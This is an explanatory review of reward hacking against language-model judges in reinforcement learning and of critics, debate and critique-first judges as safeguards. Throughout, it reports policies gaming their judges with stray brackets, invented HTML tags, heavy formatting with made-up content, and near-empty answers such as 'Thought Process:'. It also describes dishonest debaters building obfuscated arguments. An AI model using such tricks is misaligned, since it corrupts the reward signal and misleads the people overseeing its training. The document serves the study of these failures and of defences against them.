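# Critics and opponents for language-model judges in reinforcement learning: do they prevent reward hacking?

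## How a language-model judge supplies reward, and how it gets exploited

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one language model, the judge, grades the answers of another, the policy, and the grades serve as the reward for training the policy. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, which may differ from what the task calls for, so the policy's scores can rise while its answers get no better, or get worse. One proposed guard is criticism, in which either the judge writes an assessment before it scores or a second model, the critic, comments on the answer before the judge decides. Most experiments that test this guard during training date from 2025 and 2026, and their results do not all agree.

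### One training step

A language model's weights are the numbers that fix how probable each possible answer to a prompt is. Reinforcement learning adjusts them so that answers with high reward become more probable. In a common recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy begins each step by writing several different answers to the same prompt, often eight. The judge receives the prompt and an answer, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. The algorithm then compares each score with the rest of its group. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the standard formula for the "advantage" of answer *i*:

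$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the judge's score for that answer, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts. Liu and colleagues ran up to 1,200 such steps. Many recipes also add a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the starting model.

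Suppose the judge passes one answer out of eight (reward 1) and fails the other seven (reward 0). The passing answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, and each of the others gets about −0.35. If six of the eight pass, each of the six gets only about 0.54. A rare success therefore changes the weights much more than a common one, which is sensible as long as the judge hasn't passed a bad answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained policies with the judge as the only source of reward. They found that the policies adopted tricks for fooling the judge only on hard prompts, where a successful trick was often the only rewarded answer in its group.

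### Why use a judge at all

Training doesn't need a judge when a program can check the answer, either by comparing the final number with an answer key or by running the code against tests. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that such rules are hard to write for proofs and for mathematical answers with many equivalent forms. Other tasks have no answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and questions that depend on value judgements. A judge can grade all of these from written instructions.

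Ground truth is a check of correctness that does not depend on the judge, such as a reference answer or a set of tests. A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes an answer that is wrong according to ground truth, and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. Where no ground truth exists, researchers sometimes substitute a gold judge, a stronger model whose verdicts they treat as correct. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But a gold judge is still a language model, and some of their policies learned to fool it.

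Reward hacking is what happens when the judge's reward rises while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns judges that grade against written criteria, the judge's score is a sum of three terms:

$$\text{score} = \text{true reward} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Averaging over many samples cancels out noise but not bias. If a judge consistently scores long answers slightly too high, the policy's answers grow longer over hundreds of steps. In this notation, hacking is training that raises the bias term instead of the true reward.

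The biases can be crude. Some judges accept a lone opening brace as the solution to a math problem. But training can reinforce only what the policy sometimes writes, so a flaw in the judge becomes a problem only if the policy happens to trigger it. Lyu and colleagues found that which trick a policy exploits first depends on both how often the policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it. Inspecting only the judge can therefore lead to a wrong prediction of which flaw the policy will exploit first.

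### Counting both kinds of error

The simplest measure of false acceptance is a rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. A judge could bring that rate to zero by failing everything, so the rate needs a companion. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines both kinds of error in one number between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the judge's verdicts match ground truth perfectly and 0 means that they carry no information about it. Take 100 answers, 60 of them correct:

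| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 54 (true positives, TP) | 8 (false positives, FP: false acceptances) |
| Judge fails it | 6 (false negatives, FN: false rejections) | 32 (true negatives, TN) |

The formula is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{\text{passed} \times \text{correct} \times \text{wrong} \times \text{failed}}}$$

where the four terms under the root are the totals of the table's rows and columns. With these counts it gives (54 × 32 − 8 × 6) / √(62 × 60 × 40 × 38), or about 0.71.

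Suppose further training teaches the policy to make its wrong answers look convincing. It still gets 60 out of 100 right, but the judge now passes 58 of those and 30 of the 40 wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.62 to 0.88, which looks like progress to anyone who can see only the reward, but MCC has dropped to about 0.33.

Plain accuracy can miss this sort of failure when most answers are correct. With 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, a judge that passes 89 of the correct and 9 of the wrong is 90% accurate, but its MCC is 0.19. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC partly for this reason, and their working definition of reward hacking is a fall in MCC over the course of training. However, MCC also falls when false rejections increase, as they would if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct answers, so interpreting a drop requires checking which cell of the confusion matrix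 changed.

### A small judge on school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. A rule can score those answers independently, which makes it easier to see when a judge fails. Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion weights (Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct) on these problems. The judge was a frozen model three times that size, meaning its weights stayed fixed throughout the run. It received the problem, the policy's reasoning and answer, and the correct solution. It wrote a one-sentence judgement and then gave a correctness score from 1 to 5. To calculate the reward, the experimenters rescaled this score to between 0 and 2 and added up to 3 for correct formatting.

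Two curves tell the story. The judge's score went up sharply and stayed up. Accuracy on the test problems, which a rule measured and which played no part in the reward, rose for a short time, peaked early and then fell. The policy had begun to fill its answers with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge gave these high marks. The accuracies at the end of training show how much this cost:

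| Reward used in training | Test accuracy, 0.5B policy | Test accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule that checks the answer | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, with KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, with gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger policy shows the problem more starkly. It solved more than a third of the problems before training and almost none after training against the judge, whereas training with a rule-based reward on the same problems roughly doubled its accuracy. The last row shows the remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose, a penalty on large gradients that steers training away from regions where a small change in the answer produces a big jump in score. The penalty recovers most of the lost accuracy but still falls short of the rule-based reward.

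The judge was given the correct solution and only had to compare answers with it, but it still passed wrong answers once the policy had found the right superficial additions. Having the judge write a sentence of assessment before scoring did not prevent this. These are very small models, and a better judge does help. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and no safeguard, the 0.5B policy reached about the same accuracy as with the small judge and gradient regularisation.

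### A formatting style that passed wrong answers

A much larger judge can fail in a similar way. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident in a set of sixteen training runs, which covered four models with four reward mixtures each. In that run, the policy was Qwen3-4B, and its only reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to HotpotQA questions with the reference answers. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 30% to about 95%. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, it jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

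Su then checked how many answers contained the reference answer. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o passed 31.3% of the answers, while only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. The post does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. Searching for the reference words is also a rough test, but no other run showed a comparable gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of answers containing the reference answer.

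The policy had changed its layout to use headings, bold type, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", often with made-up content. Five repeat gradings of the same SimpleQA answers gave an average pass rate of 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which rules out grading noise and leaves bias as the explanation. Su also asked GPT-4o to rewrite several models' answers with more structure but the same content, and then graded them again. Models that had not learned to format answers this way gained between 7 and 13 points. The model that had learned it lost 4 points on HotpotQA but gained 10 on SimpleQA. When GPT-5 did the rewriting, that model lost slightly on both. A strong rewriter may have corrected a few facts, and the test can't rule this out because Su does not report how many rewritten answers contained the reference answer.

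Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which contained worked examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt instructing the judge to check only whether two answers mean the same thing. Su has not seen the problem since, but it occurred in only one of the sixteen original runs, so its absence is limited evidence that the new prompt prevents it.

In both cases someone noticed the problem because an answer key existed. The tasks for which people most want a judge have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues conclude that without one, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked or, therefore, when to stop training.

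### Where a critic can enter

From here on, a critic comments in words on a particular answer before the reward is set. The term has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the critic is a value function, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will probably get. The algorithm subtracts this prediction from the actual reward to decide how far to move the weights. The value function learns by making its predictions more accurate and does not interact with the judge. GRPO replaces it with the group's average score.

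Researchers have tried four main arrangements. The table uses a separate term, "answerer", for the role that produces the answer, because one policy sometimes plays both answerer and critic.

| Arrangement | Who writes the critique | Who earns reward, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Critique-first judge | The judge, openly or in its reasoning | The answerer, for a high score |
| Separate frozen critic | A second model with fixed weights | The answerer, for a high score from a judge that has read the critique |
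| Co-trained opposing critic | A critic whose weights change during the same run | The answerer when the judge accepts the answer, the critic when the judge rejects it |
| Critic with a validator | A critic that names a specific fault | The critic when an external check confirms the fault, the answerer when it does not |

The reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues are critique-first, meaning they reason at length in text before giving a score from 0 to 9. Their training, which rewarded scores close to the gold judge's, ended before the policy's training began.

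A frozen critic is the easiest way to add a second opinion, since any available model will do. Kenton and colleagues tried one in preliminary runs, but their main experiments use an opposing critic. The judge reads the question, the answer and the critique, and votes eight times. If six of the eight votes favour the answer, the answerer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single policy plays both parts under different instructions, so each step trains it both to write answers that withstand criticism and to criticise answers. The judge is a weaker model and stays frozen.

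A validator is an external tool or procedure that checks whether the fault a critic names exists. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one probable fault, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. The validator then looks up the claim or runs the program on that input. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the answerer receives 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Under the opposing-critic scheme, an invented fault that sways the judge earns the critic the same reward as a real one.

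## The argument for adding a critique, premise by premise

The idea of having one model criticise another to help a weaker judge comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018). They had in mind human judges who can't tell whether a model's answer is right. In their zero-sum game, two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. If one debater hides a weakness in its case, the other can be expected to point it out.

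With just one answer and one critique, the game has a compact form. Let $q$ be the question, $x$ the answer, $y$ the critique and $J(q,x,y)$ the judge's score for the answer. The answerer maximises the score and the critic minimises it:

$$\max_x \min_y J(q, x, y)$$

For each answer, the critic looks for the critique that lowers the score most, so the answerer's best choice is the answer that scores highest after that critique. Without a critic, the answerer solves $\max_x J(q,x)$, and the highest-scoring answer may well be a wrong one that looks good. Adding the critic helps if every wrong answer has a critique that sharply lowers its score and no correct answer does. Irving and colleagues state this condition informally as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

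The opposing critic of Kenton and colleagues plays this game approximately, since both roles improve only by trial and error. For such a critic to reduce reward hacking, four things have to be true:

1. Finding a fault, or checking a fault that someone has named, is easier than judging a whole answer unaided.
2. The critic knows something that the judge does not.
3. The critique moves the judge towards the truth, and not merely towards the critic's side.
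4. Being right then becomes the policy's cheapest route to reward.

### Checking a named fault

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first premise with a large software change. A reviewing model claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The model that wrote the code traces the function and defends the result. The reviewer replies that one library call doesn't behave as the trace assumes. The dispute narrows to which version of the library the production system runs, which a judge can look up without understanding the rest of the change.

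Irving and colleagues show how far this narrowing can go in principle. Suppose the answerer states how many primes there are below $2^{20}$ (about a million), along with the count for each half of the range. The judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. If the two counts add up to the total but the total is false, at least one of the counts is false too, and the critic says which. The answerer then splits that half again, and after twenty rounds the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect play and enough rounds, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which includes working out who wins a board game of limited length. Without a critic, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer has a proof that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy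 and don't expect trainable models to get that far.

Many arrangements allow only one critique, so the judge has to check the objection with no further exchange to narrow the dispute. Some bad answers also contain no single decisive fault. For example, the writer of a literature review may weigh twenty studies badly without misreporting any of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that the answerer summarise the evidence and state its confidence in each point, so that the critic can attack whichever point is overstated. They think this works when the considerations add up, but they are unsure about the general case.

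There is some direct evidence that checking is easier than solving. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired a stronger model with a weaker judge in five combinations, on programming-contest problems and the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly judged proposed answers 76% to 91% of the time. A model that approved all of its own answers would score the same as its solve rate, so the extra points reflect real checking. But the stronger models also had this advantage in the two combinations where the critic did not help the judge, so being better at checking than solving isn't enough to make a critic useful.

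### When neither side can find the fault

The narrowing game assumes that the critic can say where an argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges and found that this assumption often fails. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could locate the error.

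In their method for building such an argument, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports its answer, then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims will be false, but even the debater who chose them doesn't know which.

A toy version uses RSA-2048, a huge number that a quick test shows is composite but that is too hard to factor. The dishonest side claims that the number has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest side would have to factor the number to consistently identify which one. It can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

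The judge can't just believe a critic who says a long argument has a flaw but can't locate it, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, nearly every step the judge spot-checks will hold up. If the judge accepts objections that name no location, it will reject good long answers, and if it ignores them, it will accept obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to break them.

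One response is to make the answerer write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. The 2018 version of debate assumed that the honest side could simulate exponentially many steps. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning was short.

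The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changes the critic's job. A prover splits its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one and only gives probabilities that the subclaims are true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. At that last step the prover receives

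$$A \times (t - \hat{p})$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimator's probability and $t$ is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 if not. $A$ is +1 for a bet that the probability was too low, −1 for a bet that it was too high, and 0 for no bet. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds carry smaller rewards for catching the estimator in an inconsistency.

Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true, and exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator can consistently rate the claim as false and give each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true, because one false subclaim makes the claim false. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Betting "too high" also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though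 the estimator never found the flaw.

The same defence can work against an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true and necessary, the estimator can still give each one 0.9 and call the conclusion false, and the prover can show only that each probability was 0.1 too low. The theorem therefore requires the honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's truth value changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some modest $\rho$. For a claim about what most studies of a drug found, $\rho = 4$ when two-thirds of them agree. For a chain of ten necessary steps, $\rho = 10$. In a debate with $d$ levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the claim about the drug and 1/10,000 for the chain.

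The protocol thus limits false acceptances by tolerating false rejections, since it rejects correct answers that have no stable argument. It is poorly suited to long proofs in which every step matters. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number has to stay small. The guarantee concerns idealised players. Three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, traced it to the definition of stability, and corrected it.

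### What the critic knows that the judge does not

A critic can have an advantage over the judge because it has seen more or because it is more capable. Early experiments mostly relied on the critic seeing more. In one by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, while two players saw the whole image. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels, it picked the true digit 88.9% of the time if the dishonest player had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if that player could change its claim. Neither player could misreport a pixel, but a critic that writes sentences can invent evidence.

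Later studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters read the story, and the judge sees only the question, the possible answers and whatever the debaters quote. This set-up favours debate because the debaters always know something the judge doesn't, and the judge can trust their quotations because a program checks them against the story. A judge that hasn't read the story also does poorly alone, so almost any relevant quotation will help. As Elasky and colleagues note in reviewing this work, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, which suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. In RLAIF the judge normally sees the whole question and answer, so this kind of help is less available.

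The results up to 2024 fit this reading:

- *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debaters that Anthropic trained by reinforcement learning on hidden passages. Training the judge alongside them, with the correct answers as labels, raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters by themselves had no strong effect on accuracy.
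- Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness, without training them, helped further.
- Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and images. Where the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat a judge that simply answered the question itself.
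- Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, returned to hidden stories and did train the debaters. They used a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes the speeches a judge favoured more probable and the others less so. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a "consultant", a model that argues for one answer with no opponent, and found that a more persuasive consultant did not make the judge more accurate. They then showed the judge speeches from two consultants that argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches. This closed most of the gap between debate and a single consultant, so debate's benefit came more from hearing both sides than from rebuttal. But debate was the only setup in which the judge became more accurate as the models got better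 at winning, which is the trend that matters if the models keep training.

When the judge can see everything, the critic has to be more capable than the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic read the proposed answer and either agreed or disagreed with it. They compared this setup with one in which the proposer argued for its own answer unopposed. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit there did not come just from having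 an extra opinion.

This complicates the common choice to have one policy play both answerer and critic. Irving and colleagues favoured using the same weights because it keeps the two sides evenly matched, and a critic trained this way improves as the answerer does. But the critic is also likely to share the answerer's misconceptions, and when one of these leads to a wrong answer, the critic may be unable to identify the error. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments erred mostly by approving wrong answers. An opposing critic loses reward if it approves an answer, so when it couldn't identify the error, it would have to guess at a fault or invent one.

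### Towards the truth or towards the critic

A knowledgeable critic helps only if the judge makes good use of the critique. Elasky and colleagues examined the judges' written reasoning to measure how often a correct verdict rested on the judge's own checking. In the three combinations where debate helped, the rate was 91% or more with a critic present. In one of the others, with gpt-oss-20b as judge, the rate dropped from 82% when the proposer argued alone to 31% in a debate. The judge had started to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Where debate helped, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and false rejections stayed about level, which is desirable in a reward.

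That result may not carry over to an opposing critic. In the successful combinations, the judges' scores were within three points of the critics' own, and a judge could come close to those scores by copying a good critic's opinion. Copying works as long as the critic reports its actual assessment. A critic rewarded for every rejection has an incentive to object to every answer, so the objection itself gives the judge no information. Only the content of the objection can help, and only if the judge can assess it.

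Weaker judges are often bad at using a debate to correct their judgments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over scientific and technological claims, one defending the true statement and the other the false one. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when they heard from a single consultant instead. Language-model judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.068). Theoretical work that the paper cites suggests using several diverse judges, since a dishonest debater can win by exploiting one judge's systematic error. Carro and colleagues tried panels of up to seven models, but none of the panel methods significantly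 improved the group's accuracy.

Truth seems to have some natural advantage in argument, but not a dependable one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models arguing with people were about equally persuasive for true and false claims when the person was unsure. False claims did relatively worse only when the person was already confident of the truth. The advantage of truth was also smaller for language models than for human persuaders. Part of this advantage may come from models arguing better for positions they hold, the finding stated in the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Training that rewards a critic for rejections regardless of its beliefs could reduce that part of the advantage.

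Irving and colleagues anticipated much of this. They worried that a judge might keep believing a false statement whatever the opponent said, but argued that the judge can be biased as long as it is good enough for honest play to win. Nobody knows in advance where that threshold lies for a particular judge and task. They also conceded that training models to be as convincing as possible sounds like training them to deceive. They replied that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a model to fool its reward function, and that in a debate the opponent is at least rewarded for exposing the trick.

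### What being right is worth

The last premise concerns incentives, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows what a critic would have to change. Let $p$ be the policy's accuracy, $a$ the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers, and $f$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward is

$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

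Raising accuracy by a small amount $\Delta p$ adds $(a-f)\,\Delta p$ to the reward, so the difference $a-f$ is what the judge pays for being right. Start with $p = 0.4$, $a = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$:

| Situation | $a$ | $f$ | Expected reward | Value of accuracy, $a-f$ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| Persuasive presentation, no critic | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
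| Critic holds false acceptances down | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| Critic also gets correct answers rejected | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Persuasive presentation raises the reward by 0.30 without making any more answers correct. To get the same increase from the original judge through accuracy alone, the policy would have to go from 40% to about 83% correct. Persuasive presentation also weakens the incentive to improve accuracy afterwards, because ten more percentage points now add only 0.02 to the reward, down from 0.07 at the start.

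A critic that keeps $f$ at 0.3 removes most of the reward to be gained from presentation and triples the value of added accuracy, from 0.2 to 0.6. If the critic also persuades the judge to reject a third of the correct answers the judge would otherwise have accepted, that value halves to 0.3.

Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, only the differences between answers matter. With large groups, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

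$$\frac{a-f}{\sqrt{R(1-R)}} = \frac{\text{MCC}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

At a given accuracy, then, the push towards correct answers is proportional to MCC. This is another reason to monitor MCC during training, since when it falls, the reward matches correctness less closely and also pushes the model less strongly towards correct answers.

A high value of $a-f$ doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn to write more correct answers rather than more convincing wrong ones. In the third row of the table, raising $f$ by 0.1 through better presentation adds 0.06 to the reward, as much as ten points of accuracy would. On hard prompts, where Lyu and colleagues saw policies pick up tricks, the policy may almost never write a correct answer, and then nearly all of its reward comes from false acceptances. If every answer in the group is wrong and the critic gets them all rejected, they earn the same reward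 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, which is better than learning a trick.

The 2018 argument also assumes that training settles near the best play for both sides. Irving and colleagues describe how it might cycle instead. Once both players become honest, the critic gets no practice at catching lies and loses the skill, so one player starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of opponents saved from earlier steps can sometimes break the cycle, but they offer no guarantee. Training runs have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking under debate, but they cite a similar experiment in which the critic learned to win with spurious critiques.

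## Judges that write a critique before they score

The simplest way to add criticism is to have the judge write it. In the previous section's notation, a critique-first judge produces both the critique $y$ and the score $J(q,x,y)$. It gets no reward for choosing the critique that lowers the score most, so any benefit has to come from writing the critique. Writing first lets the judge work in steps, for instance by solving the problem and then comparing results, whereas a judge that outputs only a number must do all its checking in a single pass through the network.

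### A critique followed by a number

The older source of reward is a reward model. Engineers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small "reward head" that outputs one number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, $x^+$ preferred and $x^-$ not, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(q,x^+) - r(q,x^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other.

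In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024), Ankner, Paul and colleagues kept both the word-predicting layer and the reward head, so that the model could write a critique and then score the answer in light of it. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in three steps:

1. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, writes a critique of each answer, and the reward model learns to imitate these critiques.
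2. The reward model writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the larger model's.
3. The reward head learns from the preference pairs, with each answer now accompanied by the model's own critique. Training on critique writing continues alongside, so that the model doesn't lose the skill.

In use, the reward head will see only the model's own critiques, so the second step helps even though it seems to lower quality. When Ankner and colleagues skipped this step, the reward models became worse at picking good answers.

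The main test was *RewardBench*, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The reward model gets a pair right if it gives the better answer the higher score. Writing a critique first raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for the 8B model and 5.84 for the 70B model. On chat and safety prompts, the 8B model with critiques was more accurate than the 70B model without them.

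Ankner and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and measured how often the chosen answer beat one from a 70B model. Critiques raised this win rate by only 1.84 and 0.89 points. Llama-3.1-405B judged the comparisons. It had also labelled the training pairs and written the original critiques, so even these gains reflect one model's preferences. Choosing among 16 samples also puts little optimization pressure on a reward model, because every candidate is an answer the unmodified policy already writes fairly often.

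*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that learns from its own critiques instead of those of a larger teacher, which a developer of the most capable models would not have. The model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The method keeps a pair of answers only if the answer people preferred has the higher average score. The model then either merges the critiques of an answer into a summary or ranks them and keeps the best. Training focuses on critique writing at first and shifts to the reward head in the last pass through the data, because repeated passes improve the critiques but make the reward head overfit. Accuracy across three benchmarks was 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and prompted judges.

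The filter checks whether a critique comes with the right score but not whether its reasons are true, and a model can reach the right preference for a bad reason. It also discards the pairs that the model misjudges on average, which are the ones that would reveal its systematic errors. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses the first problem by comparing critiques with the reasons that human annotators gave. If a critique makes $a$ separate claims, the annotators' list has $h$ items, and the matches between them add up to $M$, the critique scores $2M/(a+h)$. For example, a critique with four claims, three of which fully match items on a list of five, scores 6/9, or 0.67. GPT-5.5 extracts and matches the claims, so this check also relies on a language model.

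### Learning to reason from the verdict alone

Reinforcement learning can also train the judge's reasoning, with no example critiques to imitate. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a judge a prompt and two answers, had it reason and name the better one, and rewarded it for being right. This requires pairs whose better answer is known, so they built 22,000. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reached the wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary chatbot requests, a model produced the worse answer by distorting the request and answering the distorted version, so the answer was fluent but addressed a slightly different question.

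Judges that write a critique before they score often favour whichever answer comes first. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore showed the judge each pair in both orders and rewarded it only if it picked the better answer both times. They also trained a version that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10, which suits reinforcement learning better because each answer needs only one call to the judge. They rewarded this version when it gave the better answer in a pair the higher score.

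The table compares the two-answer judges with the Llama models they started from. All figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Test | 8B, before | 8B, J1 | 70B, before | 70B, J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| PPE Preference (human votes between chatbots) | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness (answers to questions with a known result) | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
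| JudgeBench (hard pairs, right in both orders) | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |

The larger judge improved by 7.2 points on tasks with a correct result, but by only 0.4 at predicting which answer people would like. Some of the gain must come from the extra training data, since the starting models hadn't seen the 22,000 pairs. With a score of 60% on JudgeBench, the judge was still wrong on four in ten hard pairs in at least one order of the two answers. Xu, Zhou and colleagues, who also train judges by reinforcement learning, describe language-model judges in *J4R* as weak on answers that take substantial reasoning to assess.

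The trained judges developed sensible practices: listing criteria, writing their own reference answers and rechecking their initial assessments. But the reward depended only on the verdict, so the training didn't directly require the written reasoning to be accurate.

### What a fixed test leaves out

People who build a benchmark choose its answers without reference to the judge. A policy in training keeps adjusting its answers to the judge's scores, so it can find mistakes in the judge's scoring that the benchmark would almost never reveal.

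Suppose a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain odd phrase, and that one answer in 20,000 contains it. *RewardBench* has 5,970 answers, so it probably doesn't include the phrase, and a single error would hardly change the judge's accuracy. In a training run of 1,200 steps with about a thousand answers per step, the phrase would appear about 60 times at that rate, and each time it was rewarded, the policy would become more likely to use it again.

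*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a training run collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. Partway through, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 5,000 further questions, 94% of its answers were only the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the policy's answers correct.

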